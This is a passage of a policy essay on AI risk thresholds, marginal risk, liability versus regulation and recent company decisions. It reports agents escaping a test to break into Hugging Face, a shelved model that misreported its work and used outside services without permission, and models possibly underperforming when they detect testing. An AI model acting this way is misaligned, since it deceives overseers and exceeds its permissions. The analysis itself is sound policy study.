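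However, the comparison with $1 billion is not very informative. The law's figure applies to a single incident, as Anterola and colleagues note, while theirs is a yearly total made up mostly of small crimes. A billion dollars is 0.2% of their estimate for existing cybercrime. Many ordinary technologies, such as email, probably add more than that to cybercrime, and few people would ban them from public use.

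The proposed threshold doesn't depend on these sums. A model would need extra safeguards once it could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, using a fixed amount of computation. No model before 2026 had completed it even once, so crossing this threshold seems to mark a real change in ability. Higher thresholds would cover finding vulnerabilities without human help and breaking into well-defended systems.

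Anterola and colleagues would require the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero, so that one lucky success isn't enough to cross the threshold. But with the kind of interval they chose, a single success always puts the lower end above zero. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a 63% chance in a hundred. They are right to insist on fixing the number of attempts in advance, but that number effectively determines how strict the threshold is.

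### Biological attacks and faster AI research

Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection. Their method multiplies the chances of getting through each stage, but they don't produce a number from it. If attackers could use several alternative routes through a stage, their chance of getting through it is higher than for any single route.

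This structure explains why a model could do very well on tests of knowledge without adding much risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that a group has a 50% chance of planning an attack properly and a 1% chance of managing the practical work. Its overall chance of success is 0.5%. Perfect planning advice could at most double that, to 1%, while raising the chance of managing the practical work to 10% would increase the overall chance tenfold, to 5%. Most current tests measure the planning and knowledge stages, but Anterola and colleagues warn that automated laboratories and specialised design tools are making the practical stages easier.

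The main obstacle is the lack of data to check the estimates against. Cybercrime is common, but sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare for anyone to observe how often they succeed. Anterola and colleagues therefore describe only what a threshold might look like once experts have estimated the effect of AI on each stage. A model would cross it if, for example, the chance of success at least doubled at the 90th percentile of the simulated results, and if the improvement came mainly from the stages that are now hardest. This threshold is fairly cautious because it would require extra safeguards even if there were only a one-in-ten chance that the true increase was that large.

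A doubling is also the threshold that Anthropic chose in advance for its own trials. Anterola and colleagues report that participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below the threshold. Anthropic later judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so we can't tell whether any of these differences are real. A model might also do worse because it detects that it is being tested.

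The third proposed threshold is about AI that speeds up AI research, which could make every other risk arrive sooner. Anterola and colleagues don't try to estimate harm here. A company would cross the threshold if its models improved at least five times as fast as their earlier trend for three months or more. Anthropic's best score on its version of an index that combines many tests rose by 16 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview, or about 43.6 points a year. The earlier trend was 16.4 points a year, so progress was about 2.7 times as fast and didn't cross the threshold.

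This rule is easy to check, but it can only detect an acceleration that has already happened. It also doesn't show that AI caused the acceleration, although faster progress might justify more caution whatever the cause.

### Should only the added harm count?

The formula subtracts the harm that would happen anyway. In a 2024 paper, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues defended this approach for models with openly available weights, arguing that such a model should be judged by its marginal risk compared with the internet and other existing tools. An assessment should therefore describe the existing threat and the defences against it, then look for evidence that the model makes the threat worse, and consider how easily new defences could deal with any increase. They found that research at the time was not good enough to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks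 and biological weapons.

This is a good objection to many alarming demonstrations. If a chatbot gives someone dangerous instructions that a library also has, the demonstration doesn't show that the chatbot made an attack more likely. The trials described above compare AI with the internet for this reason.

A model's marginal risk, the risk it adds to that of existing tools, depends on which tools we compare it with. Suppose that each new model raises the risk by 5% over the one before. Every developer can truthfully say that its release makes little difference, but after twenty releases the risk is about 2.7 times as high (1.05²⁰). If two equally dangerous models come out at the same time, each may have a marginal risk of zero, because people could have used the other.

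One solution is to use a fixed baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological and chemical threats compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so models released since then don't count as part of the baseline. Anterola and colleagues also fix their trend in AI progress, because a steady acceleration would otherwise keep raising the trend and might never cross the threshold.

Both comparisons are useful, but for different decisions. A company that wants to know what it would achieve by withholding a model should compare it with the tools people would use instead. Even then, a rival's plan to release a similar model next year doesn't prevent harm this year. A government deciding whether AI as a whole has become too dangerous should compare it with a fixed point in the past, because a government can make rules for all developers at once.

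### Established harms and unrealised risks

An estimate also deserves more confidence when people have already seen the harm it describes. Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that have already led to documented harm from less certain ones that could be severe. Several risks fall partly into both groups.

| Risk | What people have documented | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Fake content | Fraud, blackmail and sexual images made without consent | How common and severe these harms are |
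| Manipulation | Attempts to influence political opinions and deceive people | Whether AI works better than people do outside experiments |
| Cyberattacks | Use by criminals and groups linked to states | Whether AI has increased the overall number or severity of attacks |
| Malfunctions | Medical misdiagnoses, mistakes in legal briefs and financial losses | How often groups of AI agents fail together |
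| Biological and chemical weapons | Relevant abilities in tests | How far practical obstacles still prevent attacks |
| Loss of control | Some relevant abilities, such as telling tests from real use | Whether systems will become able to escape control for good |

Even for the established harms, much of the evidence comes from individual cases, so we can know that a harm is real without knowing N, p or h. Recorded attacks on computer systems have increased, but this could be because criminals use AI or because companies have become better at detecting attacks.

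Bengio and colleagues say that policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may impose measures that don't work, but if they wait for conclusive evidence, people may suffer preventable harm.

Bengio and colleagues' evidence ends before December 2025, and part of it is out of date. They wrote that nobody had reported an AI system carrying out a complete cyberattack by itself in the real world, but that was before the Hugging Face break-in. They also thought current systems lacked the abilities needed for a loss of control, which they define as having no clear way to regain control. The break-in doesn't refute this, since the agents didn't escape permanently.

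## Should safety rules respond to capabilities or to incidents?

A government can tell AI developers in advance what precautions to take, or it can leave them alone and make them pay for any harm they cause. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared these approaches for accidents of all kinds. A company that expects to pay for every injury has a reason to prevent injuries, and nobody needs to write a rule for each machine. Shavell identified four factors that help decide between the two approaches:

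1. Who knows more about the risk? A company usually understands its own product better than a regulator does, which favours liability.
2. Can the company pay? If the damage could exceed everything it owns, the threat of a lawsuit is too weak, which favours regulation.
3. Might it escape a lawsuit? Victims may not know who hurt them, or may fall ill only decades later. This also favours regulation.
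4. What does each system cost to run? Courts get involved only when somebody is hurt, whereas regulators have to check companies that would never have hurt anyone.

Shavell thought existing practice fits these factors fairly well. Governments leave most everyday accidents to the courts and regulate activities like pollution, where the damage can be enormous or hard to trace. Lawsuits are poorly suited to the image tool because of the third factor, since fake pictures are often untraceable, and to the general model because of the second, since no company could pay for the damage from a catastrophic attack.

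Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI company is worth $1 billion and that its model has a 1% chance each year of causing $20 billion of damage. A safeguard costing $50 million a year would halve that chance. It would prevent 0.005 × $20 billion = $100 million of expected damage a year, so it is worth having. But the company can't lose more than the $1 billion it owns, so the safeguard saves it only 0.005 × $1 billion = $5 million a year. If the company also has an even chance of escaping a lawsuit, the saving falls to $2.5 million, and a company that cared only about money would not buy the safeguard.

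Suppose a safeguard costs a company $50 million and prevents $100 million of expected damage from its model. A regulator could require it, but might also require it of a second company whose model is ten times less dangerous, where it would cost the same and prevent only $10 million of expected damage. Across both companies, the rule would cost $100 million and prevent $110 million of expected damage, so it is barely worth having. The regulator would do much better if it could tell the two companies apart and require the safeguard only of the first. Capability tests are one way to tell them apart, though an inaccurate one.

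*A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) implies that it is generally better to use both liability and regulation, because regulators know too little and the threat of a lawsuit is too weak a deterrent. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also asked for regulation in addition to liability, and said that obeying the rules should not protect a company from being sued (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). This seems right, since a company that was safe from lawsuits would have no reason to take a precaution that the regulators hadn't thought of.

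Liability responds to incidents, but regulation doesn't have to respond to capabilities. Speed limits, for example, regulate how fast people drive, not how fast their cars can go. This leaves open whether rules for AI should restrict what systems can do and who can get them, or only what people do with them.

### The case for acting on capabilities

*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes a chain of events that leads to harm. Someone gets the necessary capabilities, which usually include things other than AI, and misuses them. The misuse reaches its victims by some route, and other people then respond. Intervention is possible at each stage. With the image tool, the developer could remove sexual pictures from the training data, a social network could detect and delete the fakes, and a court could punish the person who made them.

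Anderljung and Hazell accept that restricting capabilities is usually the bluntest of these methods, because the developer knows so little about what will happen later. When someone asks a model how to break into a network, the company can't easily tell whether that person is a criminal or works to protect the network, but police investigating after an attack can. Anderljung and Hazell think this partly explains why societies mostly punish crimes instead of restricting the tools.

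Anderljung and Hazell argue that restrictions on capabilities are justified when later measures wouldn't work well enough, the potential harm is large, and the restriction doesn't affect most legitimate use. Nuclear weapons meet the first two conditions, since it is hard to defend against them and nobody wants to rely on punishing their use. In the AI case that worries them most, two researchers reversed the goal of a drug-discovery model in 2021, and within hours it had produced a list of more than 40,000 toxic molecules. Anderljung and Hazell suggest offering such models only through a supervised service that filters out toxic results, with exceptions for approved researchers. They think it is probably even more important for custom chemical manufacturers to check what their customers are ordering.

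Nearly every restriction also blocks some legitimate use, and Anderljung and Hazell propose a way of comparing the two effects. We first divide the total harm from misuse by the total benefit from legitimate use. We then multiply the result by how much better the restriction targets misuse:

(harm from misuse ÷ benefit from use) × (share of misuse affected ÷ share of use affected) × (effect on each misuse ÷ effect on each use)

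If the answer is above 1, the restriction prevents more harm than the benefit it destroys, leaving aside what the restriction itself costs.

Suppose people send an image tool a million innocent requests a year, each providing one unit of benefit, and 1,000 abusive requests, each of which would do 100 units of harm. A filter that completely stops 90% of the abusive requests and 1% of the innocent ones would prevent 90,000 units of harm and lose 10,000 units of benefit, a ratio of 9 to 1, so it is well worth having. Withdrawing the tool altogether would prevent 100,000 units of harm but lose a million units of benefit.

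Suppose the harm from hackers misusing a model is 0.1 times the benefit from its legitimate use in defending networks. If a filter stopped 90% of the attackers but blocked 30% of the defenders, the harm it prevented would be only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 times the benefit it removed, so the filter would do more harm than good. A "nudify" app already causes more harm than benefit, so even a restriction that made it useless would be justified. Anderljung and Hazell call that outcome "a blessing, not a curse".

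Some measures at the capability stage barely affect legitimate users. For example, a developer can put an invisible watermark in every picture its tool makes. This helps social networks recognise fakes, although it does not stop anyone from making them.

### The case for acting on use and outcomes

The best-known argument for responding to incidents is "AI as Normal Technology", a 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the world about as much as electricity did, and at a similar pace, because organisations need decades to rearrange their work around a new technology. If they are right, we should have time to notice problems and deal with them.

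They also think the main defences against misuse should be outside the model. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud. Email providers can see suspicious links and thousands of identical messages, so they are better placed to stop the fraud. Anderljung and Hazell say much the same about personalised phishing, although they would still let developers log suspicious requests.

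Narayanan and Kapoor are especially critical of trying to keep powerful AI in the hands of a few trusted companies. They think this would be very hard to enforce as AI gets cheaper to build, and would concentrate power in those companies. They also think it would make society more fragile, since a fault in one widely used model would affect everyone at once. They prefer what they call resilience, which means making society better at absorbing shocks wherever they come from.

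The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has a financial interest in AI companies, wants lawmakers to punish harmful uses of AI instead of regulating how companies develop models. Whatever the firm's motives, under this approach nobody has to decide which models are dangerous. A law against fraud applies whether the fraudster used a leading model, an old one or no AI at all.

How much harm a government allows by waiting for incidents depends on how large the first one is. In the invented figures from earlier, the image tool harms 20,000 people a year by one unit each. A government that did nothing until there were 100 victims would have allowed 100 units of harm, or 0.5% of one year's total, and would by then know a lot about how people misuse the tool. The general model has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a catastrophic attack, so a government that waited for one would probably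 do nothing for centuries and then respond after all the harm had been done.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that nobody proposes to wait for mass murder before preparing for it. Hospitals can stockpile medicines and laboratories can watch for new diseases, which helps against natural outbreaks even if AI never assists an attacker. This is a good reply if the precautions work, but it is less reassuring for attacks that are much easier to carry out than to defend against. That is why Anderljung and Hazell make weak defences one of their conditions.

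The argument about slow adoption also seems to fit companies better than criminals. A hospital may take ten years to change its record-keeping, but users of X were using Grok to undress women in photos within weeks. The Hugging Face break-in happened while OpenAI was still testing its models, without any user misusing them. Rules about customers' behaviour would not have helped, but a rule requiring developers to contain their tests might have. Someone who wants to regulate conduct can easily accept such a rule.

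However, restrictions on capabilities work only on developers who obey them. If a dozen companies can build a dangerous model and one of them publishes the weights, it makes little difference that the other eleven held back. Anderljung and Hazell think it is still good to reduce the number of people able to cause harm, even if determined ones get around the restrictions. Delaying a dangerous capability also helps if people use the time to prepare.

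### Charging for disasters in advance

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts should make AI companies pay for the risk of a disaster before one happens. In his view, ordinary liability fails for catastrophes because no company could pay for one, no insurer would cover it, and there might be no functioning court left to hear the case. But a company that risks a catastrophe will often cause smaller accidents first, and Weil would have courts respond to those by adding punitive damages for the larger risk the company took.

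The company in the earlier example creates $200 million of expected damage a year (1% of $20 billion), but can expect to pay at most $10 million (1% of the $1 billion it owns). The missing amount is $190 million. If the same weakness in its model also causes ten small accidents a year, a court could add $19 million to the damages for each. The safeguard would then save the company more than its $50 million cost if it halved both the small accidents and the chance of a disaster. The company would save $95 million in punitive damages and the original $5 million in expected disaster payments, for a total of $100 million, which is also what the safeguard is worth to everyone else.

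Under Weil's proposal, an incident triggers the payment, but the amount depends on what the system could have done. Punitive damages would not apply in every case, and would depend on how much the precautions that could have prevented the accident would also have reduced the risk of a catastrophe. Agents that escape from a test may be much stronger evidence about that risk than a model that gives somebody bad medical advice.

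The main difficulty is that the court needs an estimate of the catastrophic risk, and experts disagree enormously about it. If the true chance of disaster were 0.1% instead of 1%, the punitive damages in the example should be $1.9 million per accident. Two rules of American law are also obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless behaviour, and in 2003 the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the ordinary damages would be constitutional. Punitive damages for an accident that did $100,000 of damage could therefore rarely exceed about $900,000. Legislatures could change the first rule but not the second, which comes from the Constitution.

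If no small accidents happen, the company never pays, so Weil also supports requiring companies to carry insurance. A company that expects to pay an extra $19 million for each small accident also has a strong reason to hide it, whereas aviation's blame-free investigations try to encourage disclosure. Weil's proposal would probably work best for accidents that a company can't conceal, or alongside heavy penalties for concealment.

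### Getting ready for capabilities that will spread

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" (2024), by Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues, starts from a different problem. Developing a given capability gets cheaper over time, so more people will be able to build or obtain it, and controlling them all will become harder. The paper argues that society should therefore also reduce the harm a capability does once it is widely available. Anderljung is a co-author, which suggests that the two approaches are more compatible than they appear in public debate.

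Measures against a harmful use of AI can prevent it, defend against it, or remedy the damage afterwards. For AI-assisted cyberattacks, a government could make attacks riskier for the attackers, help companies fix their software faster, and make sure hospitals can restore their records from backups. None of these measures requires restricting the model.

Society can start adapting before an incident occurs. When a leading company finds that its newest model can do something dangerous, similar abilities will probably reach weaker and less careful developers later. Everyone else can therefore use capability tests to estimate how long they have to prepare. Suppose a country's hospitals need two years to update their systems, but a new hacking ability becomes widely available one year after the first model has it. The hospitals will then be exposed for a year unless someone slows the spread of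 the ability or speeds up the updates.

This approach is limited by who can adapt. A schoolgirl can do little about image tools except take down her photographs, so the useful adaptation has to come from others, such as teachers who take the generated pictures seriously and websites that remove them quickly.

### What triggers the current laws?

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". A model falls under these rules if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce serious risks, and protect the model against theft. The developer must also report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

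The definition of high-impact capabilities is relative, which is a little odd for a safety rule, because some models would still count as the most advanced even if every leading model became safer. A threshold based on a fixed number of operations avoids this problem, and developers can tell before training is finished whether a model will cross it, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do. As developers learn to get more from less computation, a newer model below the threshold may be more dangerous than an older one above it.

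California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, including how they decide whether a model's capabilities could cause a catastrophe. The law doesn't generally set the level of risk they may accept. Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger.

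New York's RAISE Act is similar and applies from January 2027. Congress has not passed a comparable law on advanced models, but the Take It Down Act of 2025 addresses one misuse of them by making it a crime to publish intimate images of people, including fake ones, without their consent.

| Law | Duties before any harm | Duties after an incident |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most advanced models | Test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft | Report serious incidents to the AI Office |
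| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety plan and information about new models | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety plan | Report within 72 hours |
| Take It Down Act | Websites must set up a way to request removal | Websites must remove the image within 48 hours of a valid request |

The first three laws use both triggers, but for different purposes. A measure of capability, usually computation, decides which developers have to take care. Incident reports then help the authorities find out whether that care was enough. The Take It Down Act applies based on what somebody publishes, regardless of how capable the tool was, while the EU ban on image tools can apply before there is any victim.

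Amodei's proposals for a federal law would strengthen both parts. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the government to be able to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He would also require companies to disclose serious incidents. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, supports the power to block models but expects many disputed judgement calls because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He would rather limit how much computing power companies may use for AI research. Such a limit would slow every new capability, including useful ones, but an inspector could check it without having to agree with the company about what is dangerous.

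### OpenAI shelves a model

A company sometimes holds a model back before it has harmed anyone outside the company. In late September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the decision. Zeff (2026) reports in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave two reasons. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking for permission, sometimes using outside services even when that might be unsafe.

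These are faults in how the model tends to behave, which a test of its abilities could miss. OpenAI shelved the model because it was unreliable, but had released its predecessor, Astra, which was arguably more alarming on capability alone. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI required stronger safeguards and launched Astra that month.

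OpenAI's caution was also partly a response to an earlier incident. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in had forced the company to pause training. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra's abilities as signs of growing risk. It is hard to say which influenced the company more.

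Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra changed who could use it but didn't remove any of its abilities. It delayed the public's access to better models by a month or two, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Not releasing a model also does little to stop it from misbehaving inside the company, where the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running. California, which is suing OpenAI over that attack, would presumably say the company should have been as careful before July.

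### Anthropic delays release and training

In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until it had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect dangerous requests. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that the classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. The company also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Both measures restricted access to the models without changing their capabilities.

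On 30 November Amodei separately announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company wants to use the time to improve alignment and make the weights harder to steal. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one.

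Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's modelling, the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is presumably so small because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept it up, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The process being modelled is very uncertain, but it is hard to see how the training delay could postpone dangerous capabilities by much more than six weeks.

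That criticism is about slowing AI down, but Anthropic also had other aims. If the company makes its weights harder to steal in those six weeks, the delay could be worthwhile even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later than they otherwise would. But outsiders can't easily tell whether the weights have become harder to steal, and Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to go ahead.

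Other critics object to Anthropic's whole strategy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company shows that responsible practices are possible and competitors feel pressure to copy them. Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read AI newsletter, replies that Anthropic also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that even its own standards are "woefully inadequate". Nolan reports that more than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

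The shares rose by about 7% after Amodei's announcement. The rise may have had other causes, but it suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to cost the company much. This is somewhat reassuring if it means that companies can afford to be careful, but it is also a reason to doubt that the delay was much of a sacrifice.

### Moonshot removes an ability

The Chinese company Moonshot acted earlier, by trying to limit the capability itself. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed cybersecurity material from the model's training data and exercises, while trying to keep its general programming skill. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), summarising a Reuters report, says the model scored 81% on the company's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version without these measures.

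Moonshot had a good reason to act on capability instead of access, because it planned to publish the model's weights and so couldn't rely on filters. The company said it didn't want to publish weights that would extend the absolute limit of what AI can do in cyberattacks. This is a marginal-risk standard, which would presumably let Moonshot publish a more dangerous model once someone else had.

Moonshot's measures reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking skills only modestly. The previous version had scored 33%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The score rose by 48 points instead of the 57.5 it would have risen without the measures, so they removed about a sixth of the increase. Finding flaws in software is so close to writing good software that it may be very difficult to remove one skill and keep the other. Someone with enough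 skill and computing power could also train the published model on the missing material.

Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, praises Moonshot's account as unusually frank for a product launch, but points out that nobody outside the company could check the figures until it published the weights on 4 November. Since then anyone has been able to test the model, and Moonshot cannot withdraw it. OpenAI and Anthropic can tighten a filter the day after they discover a new kind of misuse, so they can wait to learn from some incidents. Moonshot had to decide how much hacking ability to give the public before it had seen what anybody would do with it.
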